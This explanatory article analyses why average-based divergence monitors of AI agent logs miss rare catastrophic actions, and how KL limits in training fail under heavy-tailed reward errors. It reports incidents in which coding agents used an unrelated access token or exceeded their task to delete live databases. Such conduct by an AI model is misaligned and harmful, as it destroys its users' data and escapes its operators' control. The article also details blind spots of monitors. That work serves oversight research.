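# Why average-distribution metrics can miss single catastrophic actions by AI agents

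## What do average behaviour metrics measure, and what counts as a catastrophic action?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. Companies that run agents usually log these actions. A common way to monitor an agent is to use software that summarises the log as a distribution and compares it with a reference distribution (a record or model of normal behaviour). The software calculates a divergence score, a single number for how far two probability distributions differ, and raises an alarm when the two drift apart. Such scores average over everything the agent does, but one action among millions may do more damage than all the others combined.

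On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and customer records. A production database is the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted a storage volume in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the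 token to manage web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deletions. When people arrived to pick up cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were.

The accounts differ on the backups. A day after the deletion, Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted along with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, that Railway also keeps copies offsite, and that the customer had all its data back. In *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed the recovery on the Monday.

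Later reports vary in quality. In September 2026 a developer said on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but the claim still appears in press coverage such as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. OpenAI took months to discover and disclose two incidents with its own agents that it classed as critical, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. One much-repeated story, reported by a Swedish newspaper in October, falsely claimed that an agent had wiped a finished season of a reality show. The broadcaster's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

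### From a log to a score

An operator turns a log into a distribution by fixing a list of categories, putting each action into one of them, and counting the actions in each. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) estimates the probability of category j as Oⱼ/n, where n is the number of observations in a window and Oⱼ is the number that fall in category j. The same calculation over a reference period gives the reference frequencies. The distribution leaves out everything else about the actions, including their order, targets and consequences.

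Categories and window sizes vary. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, sorts a simulated agent's actions into six tool types, from safe reads to risky execution, and uses 50 steps to establish the baseline. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring decisions by language models, compares 50 predicted labels at a time with their reference frequencies. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same general method and cites MI9, a framework that applies one of the scores below, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to an agent's use of tools. The window size limits how finely frequencies can be measured. In a window of 50 actions, any category that appears has a frequency of at least 2%.

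Five scores matter here. Write pⱼ for the frequency of category j in the current window, qⱼ for its frequency in the reference, P and Q for the two distributions, and ln for the natural logarithm. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ).

In words, it is the average, over the actions the agent now takes, of the logarithm of how much more or less frequent each has become. It is zero when the distributions match and infinite if the agent does something to which the reference gives probability zero. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids that problem by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M, where mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2:

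JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

It treats P and Q alike and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|,

which equals the share of probability that has moved from some categories to others. The chi-squared divergence squares each gap and divides it by the reference frequency, so that a given gap counts for more in a category that used to be rare:

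χ²(P‖Q) = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²/qⱼ.

Wasserstein distance needs one more ingredient, a distance d(i, j) between categories. It is the lowest total cost of turning Q into P,

W(P, Q) = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ d(i, j),

where γᵢⱼ is the amount of probability that a plan takes from category i and puts in category j, and the minimum runs over all plans that work.

Suppose an agent's actions in the reference are 80% reads, 15% writes and 5% deletions, and a new window of 200 actions has 140 reads, 40 writes and 20 deletions. The table shows how much each category adds to four of the scores.

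| | Read | Write | Delete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference frequency | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Current frequency | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| KL divergence | −0.0935 | 0.0575 | 0.0693 | 0.033 |
| JS divergence | 0.0017 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 | 0.008 |
| Total variation | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0500 | 0.079 |

For Wasserstein distance, suppose an operator places reads at 0, writes at 1 and deletions at 2 on a line. The optimal plan moves 0.05 of the probability from reads to writes and 0.05 from reads to deletions, so the distance is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15. If the operator places deletions at 100 instead, because they are far worse, the same change in behaviour scores 5.05. The operator can therefore build a judgement of harm into Wasserstein distance through d, the distance between actions, which the formulas for the other four scores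 don't allow.

Deletions have doubled in this window. Whether that raises an alarm depends on the threshold. Industry often uses the Population Stability Index, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which is 0.062 here. By a common rule of thumb, any value under 0.10 means little change, so the doubling would not raise an alarm. Ba objects that this rule has no statistical basis, since its error rates depend on the number of categories and the size of the samples. The calibrated version for a fixed reference multiplies the index by the window size, which gives 12.5, and compares the result with the level that chance would exceed 5% of the time. With three categories that level is 6.0, so the doubling does raise an alarm. A well-calibrated score can therefore detect a common action becoming more common.

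Measuring average behaviour can also give early warning of a problem that builds up gradually. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulates agents in finance with eight action categories, one of them prohibited, and 400 decisions per step. A monitor that compared observed with expected behaviour raised an alarm while probability was still shifting among the harmless categories, earlier than a monitor that counted prohibited actions could. But the simulation was designed so that the shift among harmless categories came first, and the paper limits its claim to that kind of drift. A catastrophic action may have no such build-up, as in Crane's description of a routine task followed by one command.

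### Severity and its tail

Severity is the size of the harm an action does, on a stated scale such as money lost or records destroyed. The severity of the PocketOS deletion depends on the scale: it caused more than 30 hours of outage but, if Railway's account is right, no permanent loss of records, although on the Saturday Crane would have put the loss at three months of reservations. A catastrophic action is a single action whose severity exceeds a stated limit that should never be crossed. The nine-second deletion was therefore catastrophic if the limit is one day of outage but, on Railway's account, not if the limit is on permanent loss. People have to choose the limit because it can't be derived from statistics.

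Given a severity scale, the severity S of an action chosen at random from the agent's actions is a random variable. For nearly all actions, S is zero or close to it. The exceedance probability of a threshold u is P(S > u), the chance that a randomly chosen action has severity greater than u. A quantile converts a probability into a severity level. For example, the 0.999 quantile of S is the lowest level that no more than 1 action in 1,000 exceeds. The tail is the part of the distribution that contains the rarest and most extreme values.

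A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every λ > 0, the ratio of P(S > u) to e^(−λu) takes arbitrarily large values as u increases. If P(S > u) = e^(−u), about 1 action in 22,000 exceeds a severity of 10, and about 1 in 485 million exceeds 20. If instead P(S > u) = 1/u² for u above 1, which is a heavy tail, 1 action in 100 exceeds 10, and 1 in 400 exceeds 20. Doubling the threshold from 10 to 20 therefore makes the event 22,000 times rarer in the exponential case but only four times rarer in the heavy-tailed one. Under a heavy tail, a single event can account for most of a year's total harm, and the worst event so far is a poor guide to how severe the worst future event will be.

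### Rare, unusual and harmful actions

Rare, unusual and harmful actions are easy to confuse. An action is rare if the agent seldom takes it, unusual if the reference distribution gives it little probability, and harmful if its severity is high. An agent that starts calling a newly installed search tool hundreds of times a day is doing something unusual, but neither rare nor harmful. Giving a file a name in Greek letters may be rare but harmless. If an agent was already sending customer records to the wrong address throughout the reference period, continuing to do so is harmful but normal by the monitor's only standard, the reference distribution.

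In each term of the KL formula, pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ), the logarithm measures how unusual the category's current frequency is, and the factor pⱼ weights it by how often the agent acts that way. The formula doesn't include severity, so a rare action gets a small weight whether it renames a file or destroys a company.

In Fernandez's simulation, for example, messages sent rise from 6% of actions in the first 50 steps to 38% in the last 50, while safe reads and queries fall from 72% to 26%. The JS divergence from the baseline rises accordingly, from 0.150 to 0.243. Fernandez presents this as a success, and for gradual drift it is one, since rules that check each action separately registered no violation. But the category "risky_execute" stays at 4%, or two calls, in each window, so it adds zero to any of the first four scores when the two windows are compared directly, whatever those calls execute. Fernandez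 also adds a separate term for average risk, with a weight of 0.85 for this tool. However, the weight depends only on the tool's name, so a call that lists a folder gets the same 0.85 as a call that wipes a disk.

The choice of categories can thus hide the harm before anyone computes a score. A deletion command may be routine in a test environment but ruinous in production. Abdelwahab remarks that people know the two environments mean different things "even when the API treats them the same". The API is the interface through which programs send commands to Railway, whose system handled the agent's request just as it would have handled one from an ordinary deployment script. A month before the PocketOS case, Nolan (2026) reported in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that an agent meant to clean up duplicates had erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live system. A setup mistake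 on a new laptop had mixed up what was real and what was safe to delete. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) described another confusion of live and test environments in July, involving the model Claude Opus 5.

No score built only on category frequencies can distinguish a catastrophic action from harmless ones in the same category. Suppose 5% of the reference actions are deletions, all in test environments. A window of 200 actions with the same category frequencies contains ten deletions, but one of them destroys the production database while the other nine are in test environments. If the log has a single category for deletions, P equals Q and all five scores are exactly zero, so no alarm level can separate this window from a harmless one.

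One fix is to divide the categories further by environment, target and whether a backup exists. This helps, but smaller categories contain fewer actions, and Ba notes that the KL divergence computed from observed frequencies breaks down when a category has a count of zero in one of the samples. One remedy in industry is to set the affected term to zero. Another is to merge small categories until none is empty, which puts production deletions back in the same category as test deletions. Ba recommends the JS divergence instead because it stays well defined with empty categories.

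Finer categories also need correct labels. After the PocketOS deletion, the model wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour. Still, a log that labelled the environment by the agent's assigned task would have recorded the deletion under staging.

### A running example

Suppose an operator has solved the labelling problem, and one destructive action, such as deleting a production database and its backups, has its own category and a severity above the limit. The reference distribution gives this action a probability of q = 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion), but the agent's actual rate is p = 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million). The agent otherwise matches the reference distribution exactly, and its actions are independent of one another. These rates are hypothetical and chosen for illustration.

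If all copies of the agent together take a million actions a day, the operator expects one such deletion about every 1,000 days (2.7 years), but the true average is one a day. The risk is a thousand times the reference rate, but the total variation distance between the two distributions, p − q, is just under one in a million.

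## How small can a divergence score be when one rare action does the harm?

The running example is simple enough to solve exactly. Let α be the rate at which the agent destroys the database, 10⁻⁶, and q the reference rate, 10⁻⁹. All other actions keep their proportions, so each of their probabilities shrinks by the same factor, (1 − α)/(1 − q), to make room for the extra deletions. Every ordinary category then has the same logarithm in the KL formula, and their terms add up to one:

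KL(P‖Q) = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

For small x, ln(1 − x) is close to −x, so the second term is close to q − α. Since q is a thousand times smaller than α, it hardly matters, and

KL(P‖Q) ≈ α ln(α/q) − α.

Here ln(α/q) is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and the KL divergence is about 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses almost the same mixture to study how companies train language models, but keeps only the leading term, α ln(α/q), which would give 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

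The KL divergence is small because the rate α multiplies the whole expression, while the thousandfold increase enters only through its logarithm. If the reference rate were 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, the agent would be deleting databases at a trillion times the reference rate, and the divergence would still be only 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

Suppose each deletion costs $10 million. The expected harm then rises by (α − q) × $10 million, or about $10 per action. At a million actions a day, that is about $10 million a day. The KL divergence does not depend on the cost of a deletion, so it would be the same if each one cost ten cents.

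### Comparison with sampling noise

A small KL divergence can still be useful if an operator can measure it precisely enough. But the operator has to estimate it from a finite log, where the frequencies differ from the reference by chance even when the agent behaves normally. In that case the true divergence is zero, and because KL divergence is never negative, these chance differences can only push the estimate up.

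*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) gives a lower bound of roughly (k − 1)/(2n) on this upward bias for k equally common categories and n actions, provided n is at least 15k. With 50 categories of ordinary actions and a log of 10,000 actions, the bound is (50 − 1)/(2 × 10,000) = 0.00245. A harmless agent therefore scores about 400 times the 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ that the deletions add. Unequal categories change the figure somewhat, but *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* (Agrawal, 2022) cites an upper bound of (k − 1)/n for any distribution, which is 0.0049 here.

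An operator who knows the bias can subtract it, but the estimate still varies randomly from one log to the next. As the log grows, 2n times the estimated KL divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has variance 2(k − 1). For 10,000 actions, the standard deviation of the estimate is therefore about 0.0005, still 84 times the signal.

A longer log helps because the bias and the variation both shrink in proportion to 1/n. The standard deviation falls to the size of the signal at about 840,000 actions, but the agent destroys an average of 0.84 databases over that many actions.

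### The other scores

The same example gives very different values for other scores. The middle column of the table below gives the exact value for the changed agent. The right-hand column gives a typical reading from 10,000 actions by an unchanged agent, assuming 50 equally common categories of ordinary actions and a reference distribution that the operator knows exactly. The Wasserstein distance is in dollars, with ordinary actions at $0 and the deletion at $10 million.

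| Score | Changed agent, true value | Unchanged agent, typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0025 |
| Total variation | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.028 |
| JS divergence | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0006 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0010 | 0.005 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Wasserstein distance | $10 | $0.01 |

The JS divergence can never exceed ln 2 times the total variation, so it had to be below 7 × 10⁻⁷ whatever the details.

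The chi-squared divergence is larger because it divides the squared gap, about 10⁻¹², by the tiny reference rate. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) shows that half the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence agree up to third-order terms when two distributions are close. For a fair coin that lands heads 70% of the time, they are 0.08 and 0.0823. The approximation fails when one probability has grown a thousandfold. Half the chi-squared divergence is then 84 times the KL divergence, though the full chi-squared divergence is still only a fifth of the typical noise.

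The last two rows look much better. The largest probability ratio is the highest value of pⱼ/qⱼ in any category. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) point out in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, from the same family as KL. The ratio ignores how often the agent takes the action, so it would be just as large for a harmless action that had become a thousand times more common. The Wasserstein distance equals the rise in expected harm, because the operator has based the distances on harm. If an operator knew P and Q, either score would expose the agent at once.

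### When the log lacks the action

A score can also fail because the operator doesn't know P and has to estimate it from a log. A log of 10,000 actions by the changed agent contains no deletion 99% of the time. The estimated frequency of deletion is then zero, and so is its term in the KL formula. The largest ratio stays near 1.2, and the Wasserstein distance stays at one cent. No choice of score can fix this, because a safe agent might have produced the same log.

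In the other 1% of logs, the agent has already deleted the database, and the KL score still doesn't reliably detect it. One deletion in 10,000 actions is a frequency of 10⁻⁴, a hundred thousand times the reference rate. It adds about 0.00105 to the KL estimate, raising the average to 0.0035. If the operator has set the alarm so that 5% of harmless logs trigger it, the threshold is 0.0033. By the chi-squared approximation, the alarm would then go off in about 62% of the logs that contain a deletion.

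The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, rises from its usual 0.005 to about 10 after a single deletion. But it would also rise to about 10 if the agent gave a file a Greek name for the first time and the reference rate for that was 10⁻⁹.

So far we have assumed that the operator knows the reference distribution q exactly. In practice, the operator also has to estimate q from a log, and measuring a rate of one in a billion takes billions of actions. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, 2025) attributes the extra difficulty of estimating a distribution accurately in KL, rather than in total variation, to very small probabilities. The extra difficulty disappears if every category's probability is above roughly ln(K/δ)/n, where K is the number of categories, δ is the permitted chance of error and n is the number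 of logged actions. With 50 categories, 10,000 actions and a 5% chance of error, that threshold is about 1 in 1,400, ignoring constants. The deletion's reference rate of one in a billion is about 700,000 times lower.

Bu and colleagues prove the stronger negative result that when both distributions are unknown, every estimator of KL divergence has an unlimited worst-case error, however long the logs are. Their proof uses pairs of references that produce nearly identical logs. For example, suppose an agent now takes a certain action half the time, and the reference probability of that action is either 1 in 2,000 or e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A reference log of 100 actions will probably not contain the action in either case. Yet the KL divergence is 3.1 with the higher reference probability and 499 with the lower one, and the operator has almost no way to tell from the log which is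 correct.

Estimating the divergence becomes possible if the operator can assume a limit on the largest probability ratio. With a limit of 1,000 and 50 categories, the simple estimator that Bu and colleagues analyse needs a reference log much longer than 50,000 actions. A log that long makes the error small in absolute terms, but not necessarily smaller than 5.9 × 10⁻⁶.

### When the reference probability is zero

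If q is zero, the KL and chi-squared divergences are both infinite, which in theory would flag the action. In practice, the divergence computed from the log stays at an ordinary value until the action appears there. An infinite value is then as likely to come from a harmless new category as from a disaster.

Software therefore usually smooths the reference. A common method, which Bu and colleagues use in their estimator, adds a constant c to the count of each of the k categories, so that a category with Nⱼ of the n reference actions gets the probability (Nⱼ + c)/(n + kc). With c = 1, a reference log of 10,000 actions and 51 categories, a database deletion that never occurred in the reference gets a probability of about 10⁻⁴. If the agent then deletes the database once in the next 10,000 actions, the observed frequency is also 10⁻⁴. The ratio is about 1 and its logarithm is about zero, so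 the deletion adds practically nothing to the score, whereas without smoothing it would have made the score infinite.

A longer reference log doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With a million reference actions, smoothing gives the deletion a probability of about 10⁻⁶, which is also the agent's true rate. Even an operator who knew P exactly would then calculate a divergence of almost zero.

### What a small KL divergence does guarantee

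A small KL divergence does limit how much any event's probability can change. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that merging categories can never increase the KL divergence. For any group of categories, the sum of pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) is at least as large as the same expression computed from the group's total probabilities. Merge everything into two groups, one for an event E and one for everything else. If E has probability a under P and b under Q, then

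a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ KL(P‖Q).

This inequality sets the highest possible value of a for a given b and KL divergence. The limits for a true KL divergence of 0.01 are as follows.

| Reference probability of the event | Highest possible probability | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 1.14 times |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.7 times |
| 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 times |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.08% | 790,000 times |

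This limit is useful for common events, but it allows the probability of the deletion to rise from 10⁻⁹ to about 8 × 10⁻⁴. At a million actions a day, that is roughly 800 destroyed databases a day. No proof can tighten the limit, because an agent reaches it exactly by raising the probability of E and scaling down all other probabilities by the same factor.

By the same inequality, an operator can be sure that deletions are at most ten times as frequent as in the reference only if the true KL divergence is below 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. With 50 ordinary categories, the estimate's bias alone exceeds that level until the log has about 1.7 billion actions.

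If the severity of harm has a heavy tail under the reference distribution, expected harm can rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. Kwa and colleagues use this result to show that training can go wrong even under a KL limit.

### Why a different score does not solve the problem

Treating the reference distribution Q as a forecast of the agent's next action helps show whether the problem is specific to KL divergence. A scoring rule gives a probability forecast F a penalty S(F, y) when the outcome is y. The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. If the agent's true distribution is P, forecasting Q gives an average penalty of −Σⱼ pⱼ ln qⱼ, and forecasting P gives −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ. The difference is exactly KL(P‖Q), so KL divergence is the expected regret of the logarithmic score, meaning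 the average extra penalty for forecasting Q when the truth is P.

A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution, so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. There are many proper rules, each with its own regret. A popular one for quantities such as severity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Its regret is

∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz,

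where F(z) and G(z) are the probabilities that severity is at most z under the forecast and under the truth. In the running example these differ by about 10⁻⁶ everywhere between $0 and $10 million, so the regret is 10⁻¹² × $10 million, or a thousandth of a cent. The Wasserstein distance adds up the same gap without squaring it and comes to $10.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule escapes the problem. They begin with single numbers that describe a tail. Take one agent whose worst possible action costs $1,000 and another whose worst possible action costs $10 million. Now build a third agent that copies the dangerous one with probability λ and the safe one otherwise. Its worst possible action costs $10 million, even if λ is one in a billion. Brehmer and Strokorb call any quantity T that behaves in this way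 a max-functional:

T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁)) for every λ between 0 and 1.

Statisticians' measures of how heavy a tail is also behave this way, apart from changes of sign, because the heavier tail in a mixture eventually dominates, however small its share. By contrast, mixing a billionth part of one distribution into another changes the average by about a billionth of the difference between their averages.

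Suppose a scoring function always gave the true value of T the uniquely lowest expected penalty. For the mixed agent, the difference between the expected penalties for reporting "$1,000" and "$10 million" is linear in λ, because the expected penalty under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected penalties under its parts. The $1,000 report has the lower expected penalty at λ = 0, and the $10 million report has the lower one at λ = 1, so the two must tie somewhere in between. But $10 million is the correct answer for every λ above zero, so a tie contradicts the assumption. For λ between zero and the tie, the wrong answer, $1,000, has the lower expected penalty.

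One might hope to avoid this by asking for the whole distribution instead of a single number. Write S̄(F, G) for the expected penalty of forecast F when the outcomes come from G. Let G be the truth, let F have a heavier tail, and let F_λ be the mixture λF + (1 − λ)G. If outcomes came from F_λ, then forecasting F_λ would do at least as well as forecasting G, because the rule is proper. Both expected penalties split into a part for outcomes from F, with weight λ, and a part for outcomes from G, with weight 1 − λ. On outcomes from F, the forecast F_λ can do no better than F itself. Putting these facts together and rearranging gives

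S̄(F_λ, G) − S̄(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S̄(G, F) − S̄(F, F)].

The expression in square brackets doesn't depend on λ, so if it is finite, the right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ, and the forecast F_λ scores almost as well as the true distribution. But for every λ above zero, F_λ overstates the probability of sufficiently large losses by an arbitrarily large factor. So however small a score difference an operator demands, some forecast with the wrong tail will meet it.

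In this theorem, the forecast has the heavy tail. A monitor faces the opposite case, in which the agent's actual behaviour has a heavier tail than the reference. Because the score is proper, the regret in that direction is also at most λ times the same bracket. In the running example, F is an agent that only deletes databases. Its bracket under the logarithmic score is ln(1/q), or 20.7, and λ is about 10⁻⁶. The limit is therefore 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 3.5 times the actual KL divergence.

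Under a strictly proper scoring rule, which only the true distribution minimises in expectation, any particular wrong forecast has some positive regret, and enough data would reveal it. But Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem shows that no positive regret is small enough to guarantee that a forecast has the tail right.

Using many scoring rules at once doesn't help much. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) consider a collection of proper rules that together keep every forecast with too heavy a tail at least some fixed distance ε from the truth. By the inequality above, the bracket for some rule in the collection must then be at least ε(1 − λ)/λ. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, the largest bracket in the collection is infinite. They conclude that such a collection would be "all or nothing". It could distinguish a right tail from a wrong one but couldn't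 rank two imperfect forecasts, and ranking forecasts is the main reason to use scoring rules. KL divergence has a similar defect at q = 0, where it is infinite whether the agent deletes a database once in a million actions or with every action.

### Scoring a fixed threshold

Brehmer and Strokorb themselves give part of a good reply to this. Few people need to know the shape of the entire tail. Most want a high quantile or an average over the worst cases, such as expected shortfall, and these are easier to score.

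The simplest quantity of this kind is the exceedance probability, the chance of crossing a fixed threshold such as $1 million. It is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the threshold is crossed and 0 otherwise. It isn't a max-functional, and proper scores for yes-or-no events apply to it directly. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions it as one option for evaluating forecasts of extremes.

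In the running example, the regret of the logarithmic score for this event is 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, the same as the full KL divergence, because nothing else about the agent has changed. Scoring only this event therefore removes the noise from the 50 ordinary categories without making the signal any stronger.

The remaining difficulty is that it takes a lot of data to tell a good forecast from a bad one. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of a deletion at 10⁻⁹ and another puts it, correctly, at 10⁻⁶. Under a logarithmic score, the wrong forecaster gains about 10⁻⁶ on the other after each action without a deletion, and loses ln 1,000, or about 6.9, when a deletion happens. One deletion therefore outweighs about 6.9 million actions without one, but the wrong forecaster leads until the first deletion. There is a 37% chance that no deletion will happen in the first million actions.

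Lerch and colleagues show why it is a mistake to judge forecasts only on the few catastrophes that occur. They simulated 10,000 observations, each equal to a predictable part plus random noise, and compared three forecasters. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution, and the extremist adds a large constant to the perfect forecast. The table gives their average CRPS, where lower is better.

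| Forecaster | All observations | Highest 5% only | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst on all observations but the best on the highest 5%. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Their examples include the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the failure to warn the public, and the scientists were acquitted only in 2015. Comparing monitors of AI agents using only a list of past disasters has the same problem, since a monitor that raises an alarm at every action would catch every disaster on the list.

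Selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by reporting the true density multiplied by w(y) and rescaled to total 1. If the weight is 1 for disasters, meaning outcomes above some threshold, and 0 for everything else, forecasters do best by giving all their probability to disasters.

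Threshold-weighted scores put the weight inside the score instead. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. With w(z) equal to 1 above a threshold r and 0 below it, the score covers every case but ignores differences below r. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), which uses this score to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one, explains that a forecast receives no penalty when both it and the outcome stay below the threshold. A forecast that predicts an extreme which never comes does receive one, so exaggeration no longer pays. The last column of the table shows the result: the extremist is again the worst. Lerch and colleagues found the same in forecasts of American economic growth, where restricting the comparison to the weakest quarters had made the best model overall look worse than a simpler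 one.

They saw no obvious remedy for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later supplied one.

Threshold weighting still encourages honest forecasts, but it adds no information about the tail. The perfect and unconditional forecasters have almost the same score in the last column, at 0.018 and 0.019. Lerch and colleagues found that tests with weighted scores were often no better at identifying the right forecast than tests with the ordinary logarithmic score, and sometimes much worse. In one simulation with 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution, raising the threshold made the tests more likely to favour a forecast whose tail was too light. When no observation exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast gives to values above it, and the forecast that gives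 less scores better. The forecaster who gives the deletion a probability of 10⁻⁹ leads for the same reason.

In the long run, the true distribution scores best under any strictly proper rule, but the choice of rule still matters when data are limited. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) found that fine-tuning the same prediction models with different proper rules changed how well they performed.

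Because scores compress everything into one number, Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately. Their tail calibration compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold with the forecast probability, and checks whether the sizes of the excesses match the forecast. Ordinary calibration checks can miss both kinds of error. In one of their examples, outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the forecast switches at random between an even spread from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The errors cancel out in the standard test but not near the top of the range. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) discusses adding a measure of tail miscalibration to the score during training to improve forecasts in the tail.

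Allen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed forecast such as a monitor's reference distribution, comparing the frequencies is enough as long as the comparison extends to the highest thresholds. In the running example, the true ratio of those frequencies is 1,000, which an operator would notice. But the estimated ratio is zero in any log without a deletion, and 99 out of 100 logs of 10,000 actions contain no deletions.

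## Does limiting divergence during training prevent rare catastrophic actions?

Developers also use KL divergence while they train a model, to limit how far it moves from its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they begin with a base model and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people prefer. They then adjust the base model so that its outputs score highly. The reward model has learned from a limited set of outputs and makes mistakes on unfamiliar ones, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

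E[U] − η KL(π‖π₀),

where U is the reward, π₀ the base model, π the model in training (its policy, or rule for choosing actions) and η the weight of the penalty. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the exact solution: multiply the base probability of each output by e^(U/η) and rescale. An output that the reward model overrates by 13.8η therefore becomes a million times more likely relative to the rest.

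Even a small limit on KL divergence allows an agent to delete databases much more often. An agent whose divergence is only monitored may never do so, but training searches for the highest reward within the limit. If the reward model mistakenly scores a deletion highly enough, training will push the agent towards it.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues call one such failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They split the reward into true usefulness and an error, and examine the case where the error gives the reward a heavy tail under the base model.

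A policy can earn a reward above a high threshold t with probability c/t and otherwise behave like the base model. Its extreme outputs add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward, whatever t is. If the base model exceeds t with probability F(t), the policy's KL divergence from it is roughly (c/t) ln(c/(tF(t))). Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. Under an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, which cancels the 1/t and keeps the divergence from shrinking to zero. The numbers below use c = 10.

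| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if F(t) = 1/t² | KL if F(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

If the reward has a heavy tail, the average reward can be made arbitrarily high under any KL limit above zero (Theorem 1). If the tail is light, a KL limit caps the average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does (Theorem 2). Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. Its proof raises the probability of whole texts according to their reward, then finds the word-by-word policy that produces texts with those probabilities. The theorem assumes that each step has a predictable effect, which is true when a model adds a word to a text but often false when an agent sends commands to a server.

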